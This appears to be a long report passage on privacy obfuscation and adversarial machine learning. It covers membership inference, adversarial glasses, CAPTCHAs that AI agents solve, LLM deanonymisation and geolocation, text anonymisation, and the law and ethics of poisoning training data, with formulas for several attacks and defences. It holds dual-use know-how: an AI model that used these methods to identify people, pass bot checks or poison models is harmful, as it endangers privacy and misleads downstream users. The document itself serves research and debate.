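In their master's thesis, *Evaluating VPN Defenses Against Video Fingerprinting*, Wilhelm Henriksson and Max Liman (2026) tested the live service with streamed video. A video arrives in bursts, each carrying a few seconds of film, and scenes with a lot of movement take more data than still ones. The sequence of burst sizes can therefore identify a video even when its contents are encrypted. Henriksson and Liman streamed programmes from the Swedish broadcaster SVT for ten minutes each and compared the bursts with a database of known videos.

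With DAITA on, the attack identified none of 100 videos in the first run and about 70 per cent of 86 in the second. With the VPN alone, it identified roughly 93 per cent in both runs. Making all packets the same size hardly helped on its own, since the attack still identified 98 per cent of videos.

Henriksson and Liman think the random choice of configuration may explain the difference, because each run used only one connection and so one configuration. That is plausible but uncertain, because the two runs also used different videos and the first was noisier, with the attack identifying only 73 per cent of unprotected videos. Testing the same videos over 50 connections would settle the question.

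If some configurations are weak, renewal spreads the risk without removing it. Suppose one in ten fails. Someone who connects once a day for a month, with a new configuration each time, has about a 96 per cent chance of getting a weak one at least once, but on average only about three days of viewing would be exposed. If each customer had one permanent configuration, one in ten would be exposed all month and the rest would be safe, but nobody could tell from the app which kind they had.

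In the second run, which used the same set of videos throughout, DAITA increased the average size of a recording by 48 per cent, from 244 megabytes with the VPN alone to 361. The attack compared the traffic with fingerprints of unprotected videos, so an eavesdropper who trained on DAITA's own traffic might do better.

In simulations, Pulls and colleagues protected video better by adding delays. Their random defences cut the accuracy of identifying 100 films from nearly 100 per cent to 25 per cent, using 134 per cent more data. Scrambler, a defence designed for video, cut it to 1 per cent, no better than guessing, but used 263 per cent more data.

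### Hiding whose records trained a model

A company can also add noise to a model's answers. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its patients' records and lets outsiders use it. A classifier's top score tends to be higher for records it was trained on, so an outsider who already has someone's record can submit it and look at the scores. If the model gives one diagnosis 99 per cent, when it usually gives about 80, the person's record was probably in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference. The outsider usually trains a second classifier to judge the scores. Here the hospital is the protector and the outsider is the operator.

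*MemGuard* (2019) describes a way to mislead that second classifier. It treats the list of scores as an image and calculates an adversarial example from it. Let $F(x)$ be the model's scores for a record $x$, and let $I$ be the second classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the record was in the training set. In simplified form, MemGuard looks for the smallest noise $n$ that makes this estimate uninformative:

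$$\min_{n}\; d\big(F(x),\,F(x)+n\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I\big(F(x)+n\big)=0.5 .$$

The noise must also leave the same diagnosis with the highest score. For example, scores of 99, 1 and 0 per cent might become 82, 12 and 6. MemGuard then adds the noise only with a certain probability, so the hospital can limit the average distortion. If the noise would change the scores by 0.4 in total and the hospital accepts an average change of 0.2, the hospital can add the noise half the time.

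Here too, renewing the noise would be a mistake, because an outsider could submit the same record 100 times and average the scores.

MemGuard has a more basic weakness because it changes only the scores, never the predicted label. The attacks in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), by Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues, use only labels, so they get the same answers with MemGuard as without it.

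In the simplest membership inference attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training set if the model labels it correctly. Suppose the model correctly labels all its training records and 80 per cent of others. If the attacker tests equal numbers of each, the guesses will be right for all the training records and 20 per cent of the others, or 60 per cent overall.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues improved on this by changing the record slightly and querying the model again. A model's label usually withstands larger changes to a record it trained on, so the amount of change needed to alter the label can replace the missing confidence score. For records that aren't images, they flipped yes-or-no values at random or added random noise to the numbers. With 10,000 queries, this came within four percentage points of attacks that used the scores. On images, measuring the distance to the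 nearest change of label worked at least as well as the score-based attacks.

*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) makes the related criticism that MemGuard's developers had tested it against a trained second classifier but not against an opponent who changes strategy. Stronger attacks on protected models were significantly more accurate than earlier estimates had suggested.

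In a label-only attack, an outsider must ask many questions, which a service can restrict. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) also found existing label-only attacks ineffective when the outsider can tolerate few false alarms. False alarms matter because most people aren't in any given training set. If a model trained on 1,000 of a city's million residents, an attack that wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others would produce almost 100,000 false alarms. Chaudhari and colleagues partly overcame this limit by poisoning the training data, so here poisoning reduced people's privacy. For the hospital, a larger training set may protect better than noise. In tests by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, every attack became weaker as the training set grew, because the model then treated records it had trained on more like records it hadn't.

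### Glasses and clothing

In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed coloured patterns on the frames of glasses to make a face recogniser misidentify the wearer. Unlike a fixed photo, the frames can be replaced with newly printed ones as often as the wearer likes. But the pattern can't change while the wearer walks past a camera, which takes many pictures.

Angle and lighting can both weaken such a pattern. Suppose the frames lower the recogniser's match score by 2 when the wearer faces the camera, and a drop of 1.5 is enough to prevent a match. If the wearer turns until a third of the frame is out of view, the drop might be only about 1.3. Dim light that halves the contrast of the colours might reduce it to 1. The designer can calculate the pattern from many photos taken at different angles and in different light, but it will usually be less effective in any one of those conditions than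 a pattern made for that condition alone.

The disguise also has to work almost every time, because a camera operator needs only one good match. If it had a 95 per cent chance of working in each picture, independently of the others, it would work in 60 pictures in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. The real chance would be higher because successive pictures resemble each other.

Zhang and colleagues class the glasses as a white-box method, meaning the designers had access to the recogniser they wanted to fool. Someone walking down a street doesn't know which recogniser the cameras use, so they can't test a new pair against it beforehand. The camera's owner can also run the recorded video through a different recogniser later, and switching to new glasses after the recording won't protect it.

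Adversarial clothing, which is often designed to stop a program from detecting a person at all, has more room for a pattern than glasses do. But fabric folds and stretches as the wearer moves, so the designer has to allow for distortions that don't affect a stiff frame.

### Puzzles for people and programs

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to tell people from programs, such as reading distorted letters. Renewed noise ought to work very well here, because the website can make a new puzzle for every visitor and the answer soon expires. A program gains nothing by solving a puzzle after that.

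Adversarial CAPTCHAs add calculated perturbations to the letters or pictures. DeepCAPTCHA, an early example from 2017, calculated its noise against a known image recogniser and tested whether a program could filter the noise out. The weakness of such CAPTCHAs is that a program that learns to read perturbed letters can also read new puzzles of the same type. Similarly, an eavesdropper can learn to recognise traffic through defences it has not seen before.

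Designers have since turned to visual illusions and reasoning puzzles, but multimodal models can now solve many of those too. According to *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 could solve a puzzle type called "Bingo" effectively and efficiently by taking screenshots, clicking and dragging. The paper calls existing defences "merely speed bumps" for such agents. Newer agents are probably even better at solving these puzzles.

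It also argues that a machine success rate of even 50 per cent is a critical failure and that the rate should be close to zero, because a program can try again. At 50 per cent, it needs two attempts on average, and even at 1 per cent it has about a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once in 300 attempts. A website can block an address after a few failures, but a bot's owner may have thousands of addresses. The website also can't just make the puzzles harder, because people have to solve them. If one visitor in ten failed, a shop with 10,000 customers a day would turn away 1,000 of them at the first attempt.

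Some researchers are now looking for abilities that people have and models lack. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) proposes a puzzle based on motion that a single screenshot wouldn't reveal. A program might still solve it by comparing several screenshots, a step its designers can add once they know about the test. Zhang and colleagues found that several adversarial CAPTCHAs had been tested with people and on outside models, but they found no evidence from sustained use on a real website.

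A bot's owner can also pay people to solve the puzzles. *COGNITION* (2025) cites a commercial service that combines human workers with text recognition software. Such a service can pass any test that ordinary visitors can pass, no matter how often the website changes its noise.

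## Can people hide what a model infers from their words and photos?

A VPN can hide which computer a post came from, but the post's wording and details may still reveal who wrote it, or at least roughly where the writer lives, how old they are and what they do for a living.

### Disguising a writing style

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style. A program records habits that writers rarely think about, such as how often they use "of" or "but" and which words they misspell, and compares an anonymous text with samples from known authors. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tried this on 100,000 blogs and picked the right author about a fifth of the time.

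In the same year, Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt tested whether people could avoid being recognised by their writing. Volunteers with no training in stylometry supplied samples of their ordinary writing, then wrote one short passage in a disguised style and another imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The recognition programs did no better than guessing on the disguised passages. The imitations succeeded up to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the program. Machine translation hid the author's style much less well.

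The programs had learned from undisguised writing, so the test didn't show how well a disguise works against an operator who expects one. Later researchers found that the disguised passages shared traits, which would help such an operator spot them. Keeping up a false style is also much easier for one short passage than for years of posts.

### What a language model learns from details

Disguising a text's style doesn't hide the facts in it. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the posts of 520 Reddit users and had them guess attributes such as age, location, occupation and income. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85 per cent of the time and within its top three guesses about 95 per cent of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre typical of Melbourne. The commuter names no city, so software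 that only removes place names would miss the clue.

People had worked out the correct answers by reading the posts, so the 85 per cent figure applies only to attributes that a careful reader could infer.

A model can also use such clues to work out a person's name. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, usernames and links, but kept details such as employers and interests. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous.

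Lermen and colleagues also started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000. A language model summarised each account, an embedding search picked the 100 most similar, and further models chose the best match and rated their confidence in it. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99 per cent of accepted matches were correct, the system found 45.1 per cent of the matching accounts. An older method based on fixed attributes, such as city and programming language, found 0.1 per cent. The researchers point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, and that the main change is the much lower cost.

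These experiments removed only direct identifiers. They show that this isn't enough, but not how well the system would do if people also rewrote the indirect clues.

### Adding misleading entries to a profile

A public list of app ratings or liked pages can also reveal someone's city or politics. *AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) describes a program that changes a few entries in such a list before an operator's classifier reads it. The program doesn't need to know the user's real city.

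In the first step, it looks for the fewest changes that would make a classifier infer each possible city. If $x$ is the list of ratings, $C$ is the program's own classifier and $i$ is a city, it solves

$$r_i=\arg\min_r \lVert r\rVert_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+r)=i,$$

where $\lVert r\rVert_0$ is the number of ratings changed. The operator's classifier is hidden, so the method relies on transfer.

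In the second step, the program picks one of these sets of changes at random. It chooses the probabilities $M_i$ to be as close as possible to a target $p_i$, such as the share of the population living in each city, without exceeding the average number of changes $\beta$ that the user accepts:

$$\min_M \sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{M_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i M_i\lVert r_i\rVert_0\le\beta,\qquad \sum_i M_i=1.$$

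Suppose the only cities are London and Leeds, with equal numbers of users. The classifier predicts London from a woman's ratings, but changing four of them would make it predict Leeds. To make both predictions equally likely, the program would have to change all four ratings half the time, an average of two changes. If she accepts an average of only one change, the program can change the four ratings just a quarter of the time, and the classifier still predicts London with a probability of 75 per cent.

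If everyone in both cities did the same, and the classifier was otherwise always right, it would be three times as likely to output "London" for a Londoner as for someone from Leeds. That is the same ratio as in Warner's survey, but Warner's limit holds for any algorithm, while AttriGuard's holds only for classifiers that the changes mislead.

Jia and Gong tested the program on 16,238 people who had rated an average of 23 Android apps each. On unprotected ratings, three ordinary classifiers picked the right city out of 25 for 39 to 44 per cent of users. Always guessing the most common city would be right 10 per cent of the time. Changing about four ratings per user brought most attacks close to that level. When the program and the operator's classifier were trained on entirely separate groups of users, the operator's accuracy was still below 15 per cent.

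The AttriGuard paper also tested its defence against four operators who knew about it. One trained on altered ratings, two used classifiers designed to resist small changes, and one tried to smooth away the false ratings. The defence worked against all four, although the smoothing method lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew.

After four changes, most of a user's genuine ratings remain, so a classifier that could identify the false ones might still infer the user's city. Jia and Gong left a systematic study of detecting false ratings for later. Their method also covers only one release of the data, because an operator who sees several versions of a profile could learn more by comparing them.

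### Rewriting a post until the clues are gone

Adversarial anonymisation removes evidence instead of adding misleading evidence. *GRASP* (2026) describes how one language model infers the writer's attributes from a text, with a confidence score for each. Another model edits the text to remove the clues, and the first model repeats the inference on the edited version.

The table shows how this might work on an invented post. The Meadows is a park in Edinburgh, and "haar" is a word for sea fog on Scotland's east coast.

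| Stage | Text | What the first model infers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Came off nights at the Royal and cycled home over the Meadows in the haar. Twenty years qualified and I still can't sleep in daylight. | Edinburgh, hospital worker, in their forties |
| After round 1 | Came off a night shift at the hospital and cycled home across the park in the sea fog. Years since I qualified and I still can't sleep in daylight. | Somewhere near the coast, hospital worker, probably over 30 |
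| After round 2 | Came off a night shift and cycled home in the fog. I've done this for a while and I still can't sleep in daylight. | Shift worker |

The final version keeps the complaint but loses most of what made it personal. If the writer wanted advice from other nurses, the second round would have removed too much.

Several papers refine this method. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), the first model also lists the revealing words and explains its reasoning, so that the editor can leave the rest of the text alone. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) describes a single model trained to rewrite a text, attack it, and rate how well it preserves the meaning and readability. A small model of this kind can run on the writer's own computer, so the writer doesn't have to send the unedited post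 to an outside company, which may be the kind of operator they wanted to avoid. Because the right edits depend on the text, *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) proposes learning separate instructions for different kinds of writing.

In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab and colleagues tested adversarial anonymisation with 13 language models. It protected privacy better than commercial anonymisers and kept the text more useful. The 50 participants in a user study also preferred its versions. Commercial anonymisers are fairly easy to beat, though, because they mostly remove names, places and similar details and would leave in a clue like the hook turn.

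The first model in this loop is good at interpreting text, but it isn't told that the text has been edited. A harder test would let the operator train on original posts and their rewritten versions, as with other public protection programs.

### Hiding where a photo was taken

Multimodal models can often use the buildings, plants and road markings in a photo to work out where it was taken. GeoShield and ReasonBreak add faint perturbations to photos to interfere with this inference.

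Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, try to separate the location from everything else in the photo. A language model first writes a description $T$ that leaves out anything geographical, such as "people drinking coffee outside a café". The program then subtracts the description's embedding from the photo's:

$$z_{\text{place}}\approx f(x)-g(T).$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders of a model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and captions as vectors in the same space. Another step finds revealing objects, such as a television tower. The program then calculates a perturbation that moves the photo's embedding away from $z_{\text{place}}$ and from those objects, but keeps it close to the description. It does this for both the whole photo and small patches, so that the protection also works on large photos.

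ReasonBreak, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning*, designed, is meant to interrupt a chain of reasoning. A model might infer the continent from the trees, the country from the architecture and the neighbourhood from a shop sign, so an early mistake could spoil the later steps. The program divides the photo into blocks and lists the geographical concepts $c$ in each. From a large collection of embeddings, it then picks the one that is least like any of them:

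$$e^*=\arg\min_e\max_c\cos(\psi(c),e).$$

Here $\psi$ is a text encoder, and the cosine measures similarity. Suppose a block contains palm trees and white walls. One embedding has similarities of 0.1 and 0.6 to these concepts, and another has 0.3 to both. The program picks the second because its highest similarity is lower. A trained network then turns the chosen embedding into a perturbation for the block.

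In their developers' tests, both methods made photos harder for models to locate. GPT-4.1 placed 23.2 per cent of Street View photos within 25 kilometres of their true location without GeoShield, and 3.6 per cent with it. For Gemini 2.5 the share fell only from 21.9 to 13.0 per cent. With ReasonBreak, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the correct neighbourhood about a third less often.

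Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) retested both while developing a rival. Their paper is called *Hiding in Plain Sight*, as is the unrelated study of the Czech search engine. The table shows the share of personal photos that each model located to within 25 kilometres.

| Protection | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 56.8% | 61.1% |
| GeoShield | 48.2% | 50.9% | 56.1% |
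| ReasonBreak | 43.3% | 40.5% | 51.8% |
| M-Attack, a general method | 32.6% | 39.7% | 40.9% |
| The new method | 33.2% | 35.6% | 46.4% |

M-Attack, which wasn't designed to hide locations, did better than both specialised methods on all three models. The new method's advantage was clearer at close range, where it lowered the share of photos that GPT-5 placed within one kilometre from 19.1 to 2.3 per cent. On Street View photos, GeoShield lowered GPT-4.1's 25-kilometre accuracy only from 24.2 to 16.2 per cent, a much smaller drop than its developers had found. The difference is large enough to raise doubts about whether GeoShield works reliably, although developers of a rival method may not get the best out of an older one.

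GeoShield's developers tested it against compression and blurring, but not against an operator who knew about it. The main tests of ReasonBreak included no countermeasures. Wang, Li and colleagues tried purification, but only on their own method. Purification reduced GPT-5's average error on protected photos from 194 to 50 kilometres, compared with about 20 for unprotected photos. But the share of protected photos that GPT-5 placed within 25 kilometres of the true location rose only from 20 to 23 per cent, partly because purification also removes details that the model could have used.

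### Removing a clue or covering it with noise

A perturbation leaves the clue in the photo, so, as with face cloaks, the operator can wait for a better model. If the owner crops out a street sign before publishing the photo, no later model can read it from that file. Rewriting the post without "the Meadows" gives the same protection, provided nobody has kept the original.

But removing one clue helps only if the remaining clues don't reveal the same information. ReasonBreak failed against all seven models on two photos that contained readable text naming the place. Cropping out the text would remove that clue, but the buildings might still identify the city. Wang, Li and colleagues also tried replacing houses, trees and plants with generated ones. When they used an ordinary image generator for this, GPT-5 still named the right state for about half the photos and the right country for 93 per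 cent.

Weak clues can also identify someone when combined. Suppose a city has 500,000 adults, of whom one in 100 works nights at a hospital, one in ten cycles to work and one in 50 keeps bees. If these facts are unrelated, only about ten people fit all three. Lermen and colleagues found a similar effect when they tried to match Reddit users' comments in one film forum with their comments in others. When the system was set so that 90 per cent of its matches were right, it found 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned at least ten.

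Photos can also reveal more together than they do singly. When Wang, Li and colleagues combined Claude Opus 4.5's guesses from three protected photos taken near each other, 44 per cent of the combined guesses were within 25 kilometres of the true location, compared with 27 per cent of guesses from single protected photos. The comparison is rough because the sets of photos differed, but it suggests that a program should check a new post or photo together with everything else the person has published, including old posts that other people may already have copied.

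## Is it lawful and fair to corrupt data on purpose?

Cropping a street sign out of a photo before posting it is unlikely to raise legal questions. Giving a company false data is less straightforward, and the law may treat it differently depending on how it is done. An artist who cloaks a painting alters her own work and leaves others to decide whether to copy it. Someone who runs TrackMeNot or AdNauseam sends false searches or clicks to a company's service. The members of Poison Fountain distribute faulty code in the hope of damaging other people's models.

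Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues wrote in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) that judges had had little reason to decide how existing law applies to attacks on machine learning. The position of individuals who poison data was still unclear in April 2026, according to three Monash University researchers in *In the face of rampant AI* (Stuff, 2026), which first appeared in The Conversation.

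### Computer-misuse law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Much of it concerns getting into computers without permission, which a protector doesn't do, but one offence requires no break-in. The official text, govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Almost any company's server counts as a protected computer.

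Siva Kumar and colleagues thought poisoning could plausibly fall under this offence. They discuss an experiment in which poisoned data changed the doses for a tenth of the patients in a healthcare dataset by 359 per cent. In their view, prosecutors could argue that the false examples are a kind of code. Prosecutors may not need that argument, since the offence also covers sending information. The offence is harder to apply to systems that learn from whatever people send them, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, because it isn't obvious when an ordinary message becomes malicious or when the system counts as damaged.

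The damage must be intentional, so an artist who uses Glaze has a good defense. She wants to keep the model from learning her style, and she would be happy if the company left her pictures out. Poison Fountain's members could hardly deny intent, because the project's stated aim on its website is to inflict damage. They could argue instead that they only put text on the web and that the crawler's owner caused the transmission by requesting it. A prosecutor might reply that website owners hide the links in order to get crawlers to follow them.

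The maximum sentence for a first offence is normally one year in prison. It rises to ten years if, for example, the damage impairs someone's medical care or causes losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Losses include the cost of investigating the damage and restoring the data. If checking a picture cost a tenth of a cent, a company would reach $5,000 after five million pictures. It could then also sue, but it would have to show that the defendant's own poison made the checks necessary.

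The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is broader in one respect, because recklessness can be enough. A person commits an offence if they knowingly do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and either intend to impair a program or the reliability of data, or are reckless about whether they do. The intention doesn't have to concern any particular computer or program, so not knowing which model would learn from the text would be no defence for a poisoner. The maximum sentence is ten years.

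An act is unauthorised if the person doing it isn't responsible for the computer and has no consent from anyone who is. A shop that invites customers to post reviews presumably consents to reviews, but perhaps not to ones written to spoil its model. An artist who alters a picture on her own website is using a computer she has a right to use. A prosecutor would have to show that altering the picture was also an act in relation to the computer of a company that later copied it.

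The same Act also makes it an offence to supply a program or data while believing that someone is likely to use it for computer misuse. If poisoning a model is an offence, giving away a poisoning program could be one too.

### Contracts and fraud

According to Stuff, interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. But those terms bind only people who have agreed to them. Someone who clicks on ads from a Google account has agreed to Google's terms, but an artist with her own website usually has no agreement with the company whose crawler copies it. A breach usually leads to a closed account or a claim for damages.

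In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues noted that some US courts had also treated a breach of terms as unauthorised access, and so as a possible crime. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in Van Buren v. United States weakened that argument. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, describes the court's test as "gates up-or-down", meaning that the result depends on whether a technological gate keeps the person out of that part of the system. A search box is an open gate, even for someone who enters invented searches. The court did not decide whether a contract could also close a gate. The case also concerned access to computers, not damage to them.

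Under the *Fraud Act 2006*, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or expose someone to a loss. A false statement to a machine counts as a false representation, but the gain or loss must be in money or other property. TrackMeNot's users want privacy, so their fake searches are probably not fraud.

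AdNauseam is riskier because advertisers often pay for each click. A prosecutor would have to prove that the user was dishonest and intended advertisers to lose money. Someone who only wanted to confuse a profile could deny that intention, but someone who had boasted of costing advertisers money would find it harder to do so. A freelancer who falsely lists a skill as part of a group's plan to influence a hiring platform would be at even greater legal risk if they hoped the claim would win them paid work.

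Siva Kumar and colleagues expect US prosecutors to add charges of wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) to charges of computer misuse.

### Is a cloak a kind of lock?

Copyright law might also protect artists who cloak their pictures. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the Glaze team suggested that a cloak probably counts as such a measure, and as a clear statement that the artist opts out of training. If so, a company that removed the cloak might break the law.

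This would be a powerful claim, because an artist could win even if training on her work was itself lawful. As *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) explains, courts have repeatedly held that circumvention is illegal whether or not it leads to copyright infringement, and that the usual copyright defences don't apply.

One objection is that a cloak doesn't control access, since anyone can open, view and copy the picture without a key. The cloak only limits what a model learns from the copy. Another part of Section 1201 does cover measures that limit how people use a work, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) points out that this part prohibits making tools to get around those measures, not getting around them. On that reading, an artist might have a claim against someone who distributes a program like LightShed, but not against a company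 that cleans her pictures with its own software.

Even that claim has a problem, because the measure has to restrict an act that copyright reserves to the owner. A cloak doesn't stop anyone from copying the picture, and copyright doesn't protect a style as such.

It would also be hard to say which operations count as circumvention. Converting pictures to greyscale or compressing them can weaken some protections, and websites routinely compress pictures for other reasons. The argument is weaker still for face cloaks, since the copyright in a portrait usually belongs to the photographer, not the person pictured. The Glaze team called the matter an open question.

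### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act places its duties on developers and barely covers the people who alter data. Stuff summarises the relevant rule, in Article 15, as a requirement to take appropriate measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. The article also deals with adversarial examples. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, but most image generators are not in that class.

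Developers don't have to comply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as sensitive, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

Article 15 makes no exception for protective poisoning. A developer who builds a good filter to comply with the article will probably remove data poisoned by artists and activists as well as data poisoned by criminals.

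### Florida's licence plates

Florida law addresses cameras directly. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025), in force since 1 October 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly put material on or around a license plate that interferes with its "legibility, angular visibility, or detectability" or with the ability to record any detail of it.

A decal by the musician and engineer Benn Jordan adds small dots to a license plate. People can still read the plate easily, in person or in the camera's picture, but the dots are meant to confuse the software that reads it. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* warns that a Florida driver could now go to jail for using the decal.

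The warning seems justified. "Detectability" isn't limited to human eyes. A driver could argue that the camera recorded the plate perfectly and only the software misread it, but that might not help much, because the same section also forbids any alteration of the plate's original appearance. A decal could therefore be illegal even if it fooled no camera. The law separately penalizes buying or selling a "license plate obscuring device", but defines this as a manual, electronic or mechanical device, which might not include a sticker.

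*Obscured License Plates* (Kerner, 2025) gave Florida's police extra guidance on ordinary plate frames in December. The company Ticket Toro has since asked a federal court to block the ban on altering and obscuring plates, arguing that it is too vague. According to SlashGear's *Lawsuit Could See Florida License Plate Law Declared Unconstitutional*, Miami-Dade County alone had issued more than 400 tickets, and police arrested one driver whose frame partly covered the "S" in "Sunshine State". The court had not ruled at the time of that report.

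### What remains undecided

No court appears to have answered the questions in the last column of this table.

| What someone does | Main legal risk | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a cloaked picture | UK computer-misuse law | Is this an act in relation to the computer of a company that later copies it? |
| Sends fake searches | Breach of contract | Can a contract alone make the searches unauthorised? |
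| Clicks on every ad | Breach of contract, fraud | Is it dishonest, and does the user intend advertisers to lose money? |
| Distributes poisoned text | US and UK computer-misuse law | Is a model that learns from it "damaged", and who caused the transmission? |
| Removes a cloak | Section 1201 | Does a cloak control access to the picture? |
| Puts a dotted decal on a Florida plate | Florida's 2025 law | Does misleading only the software affect "detectability"? |

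### The case for people with little power

Brunton and Nissenbaum defend obfuscation mainly on the grounds that power and knowledge are unequal. A company decides what to collect, and the person usually can't see what it has stored, what it infers or who buys the results. Because refusing can leave people much worse off, they argue that misleading the collector can be a reasonable way to resist. Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), all at Google DeepMind, similarly call for "technologies of resistance" that restore control to people whose data is collected.

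Shan and colleagues make the same argument for artists, because AI companies can choose whether to honour artists' requests not to train on their work. But one of their examples is Disney, which might apply Nightshade to pictures of Cinderella and agree with other companies on who poisons "mermaid". Shan and colleagues had also begun talks with several companies that wanted to use Nightshade. Disney can hire lawyers and negotiate licences, so a defence based on weakness hardly applies to it, and it would need a different one, such as a right to protect its property.

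People with little power can still wrong others, and Brunton and Nissenbaum take the main ethical charges seriously, including dishonesty. That charge is weak against a cloaked portrait, since human viewers see the right person and nobody makes a false statement to them. Fake searches mislead a company, but the company may have no good claim to the truth about a user's illnesses. The charge is much stronger against a web page with false medical advice, because people as well as machines may read it.

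Another objection is that TrackMeNot's users free ride on a search engine that other people's data helps to pay for. This seems fairly harmless if everyone can install the add-on for free and nobody else is worse off. It would be less harmless if a company made up for the lost data by collecting more from everyone else.

Whether fake searches are wasteful depends on how many are sent and how much their protection is worth. One person's fake searches use few resources, but if all the 350,000 people who had downloaded TrackMeNot by 2008 had run it day and night at ten searches a minute, they would have sent about five billion a day. Much of that traffic would have been wasted, since extra fakes did little to hide the real searches in Peddinti and Saxena's simulation.

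The most serious objection is that corrupting data can pollute shared data, some of which serves people who had no part in collecting it. A health agency might use searches for "fever" to spot an outbreak of flu. TrackMeNot takes phrases from the news, so it could send more searches about flu when newspapers wrote about it, and the agency couldn't easily correct for that. Warner's randomised response avoids this problem because the total can still be recovered. People have much less excuse for simply lying to a collector that offers something like it. Spoiling a data broker's private list of people's interests is easier to defend, since the public gets little from it.

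### Poisoning as civil disobedience

The article from The Conversation argues that poisoning, even where it is illegal, may be ethical civil disobedience if governments let AI companies violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work. It compares poisoners with hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls and farm workers who broke machinery, and places them in a tradition that includes Rosa Parks and the Alabama bus boycott. It quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience a stabilising device of a constitutional system, "although by definition an illegal one".

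By that definition, someone who lawfully cloaks a selfie isn't practising civil disobedience and doesn't need this defence. Rawls also said that people who practise civil disobedience act publicly, appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences. Rosa Parks broke the rule openly and was arrested under her own name. Poison Fountain announces its aims publicly, but its members are anonymous and say they work for the companies whose products they want to damage, which is closer to sabotage. Sabotage can sometimes be justified, but it needs a stronger argument because saboteurs ask others to trust their judgement without being answerable for it.

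The salted sugar also illustrates another problem, since it was the guests who drank the coffee.

### Harm to bystanders

Stuff's article concedes that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. Someone who follows a chatbot's wrong advice suffers more directly than the company that trained the chatbot.

TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* warns that the movement to poison AI carries a huge risk of collateral damage. The risk is greatest where reliable data is scarce. A few hundred pages giving a false dose could make a model wrong about a rarely used drug but would hardly affect what it learned about aspirin. The largest AI companies can probably afford the best filters, so indiscriminate poison may do the most harm to universities and small developers.

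A developer who builds a medical model from unchecked web pages shares the blame, because ordinary errors on those pages could also hurt patients. But this doesn't excuse someone who adds errors deliberately. Under UK law, an unauthorised act that causes serious disruption to health services can bring up to 14 years in prison, and one that causes serious illness or injury can bring a life sentence. Both penalties can apply even if the person was reckless about the damage and didn't intend it.

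Poison Fountain's members can't control who uses a model that has learned from their faulty code, or what they use it for. An artist's cloak carries much less risk of this kind, because if it works, somebody gets a bad imitation of her style.

### The same methods in criminal hands

Criminals can use these methods too. Researchers have altered ransomware so that the commercial antivirus program Cylance classified it as harmless, and Siva Kumar and colleagues discuss changes to a cheque that would make a bank's software read a larger amount. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) discusses data corruption as a military strategy that could also seriously affect civilian data.

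This is a reason to distribute new tools carefully, but a weak reason to condemn everyone who uses them. The basic methods have been public for over a decade, so a ban on cloaking programs would hinder artists more than a competent gang. Siva Kumar and colleagues also ask researchers to consider the benefits of adversarial examples, such as helping dissidents under an oppressive government avoid face recognition by wearing printed glasses. A burglar could wear the same glasses, but it makes more sense to punish the burglary than to ban the glasses.

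### Aim, proportion and openness

Many of these cases differ in purpose. Hiding one's own face or keeping one's own pictures out of a training set is much easier to justify than making a product worse for everyone who uses it.

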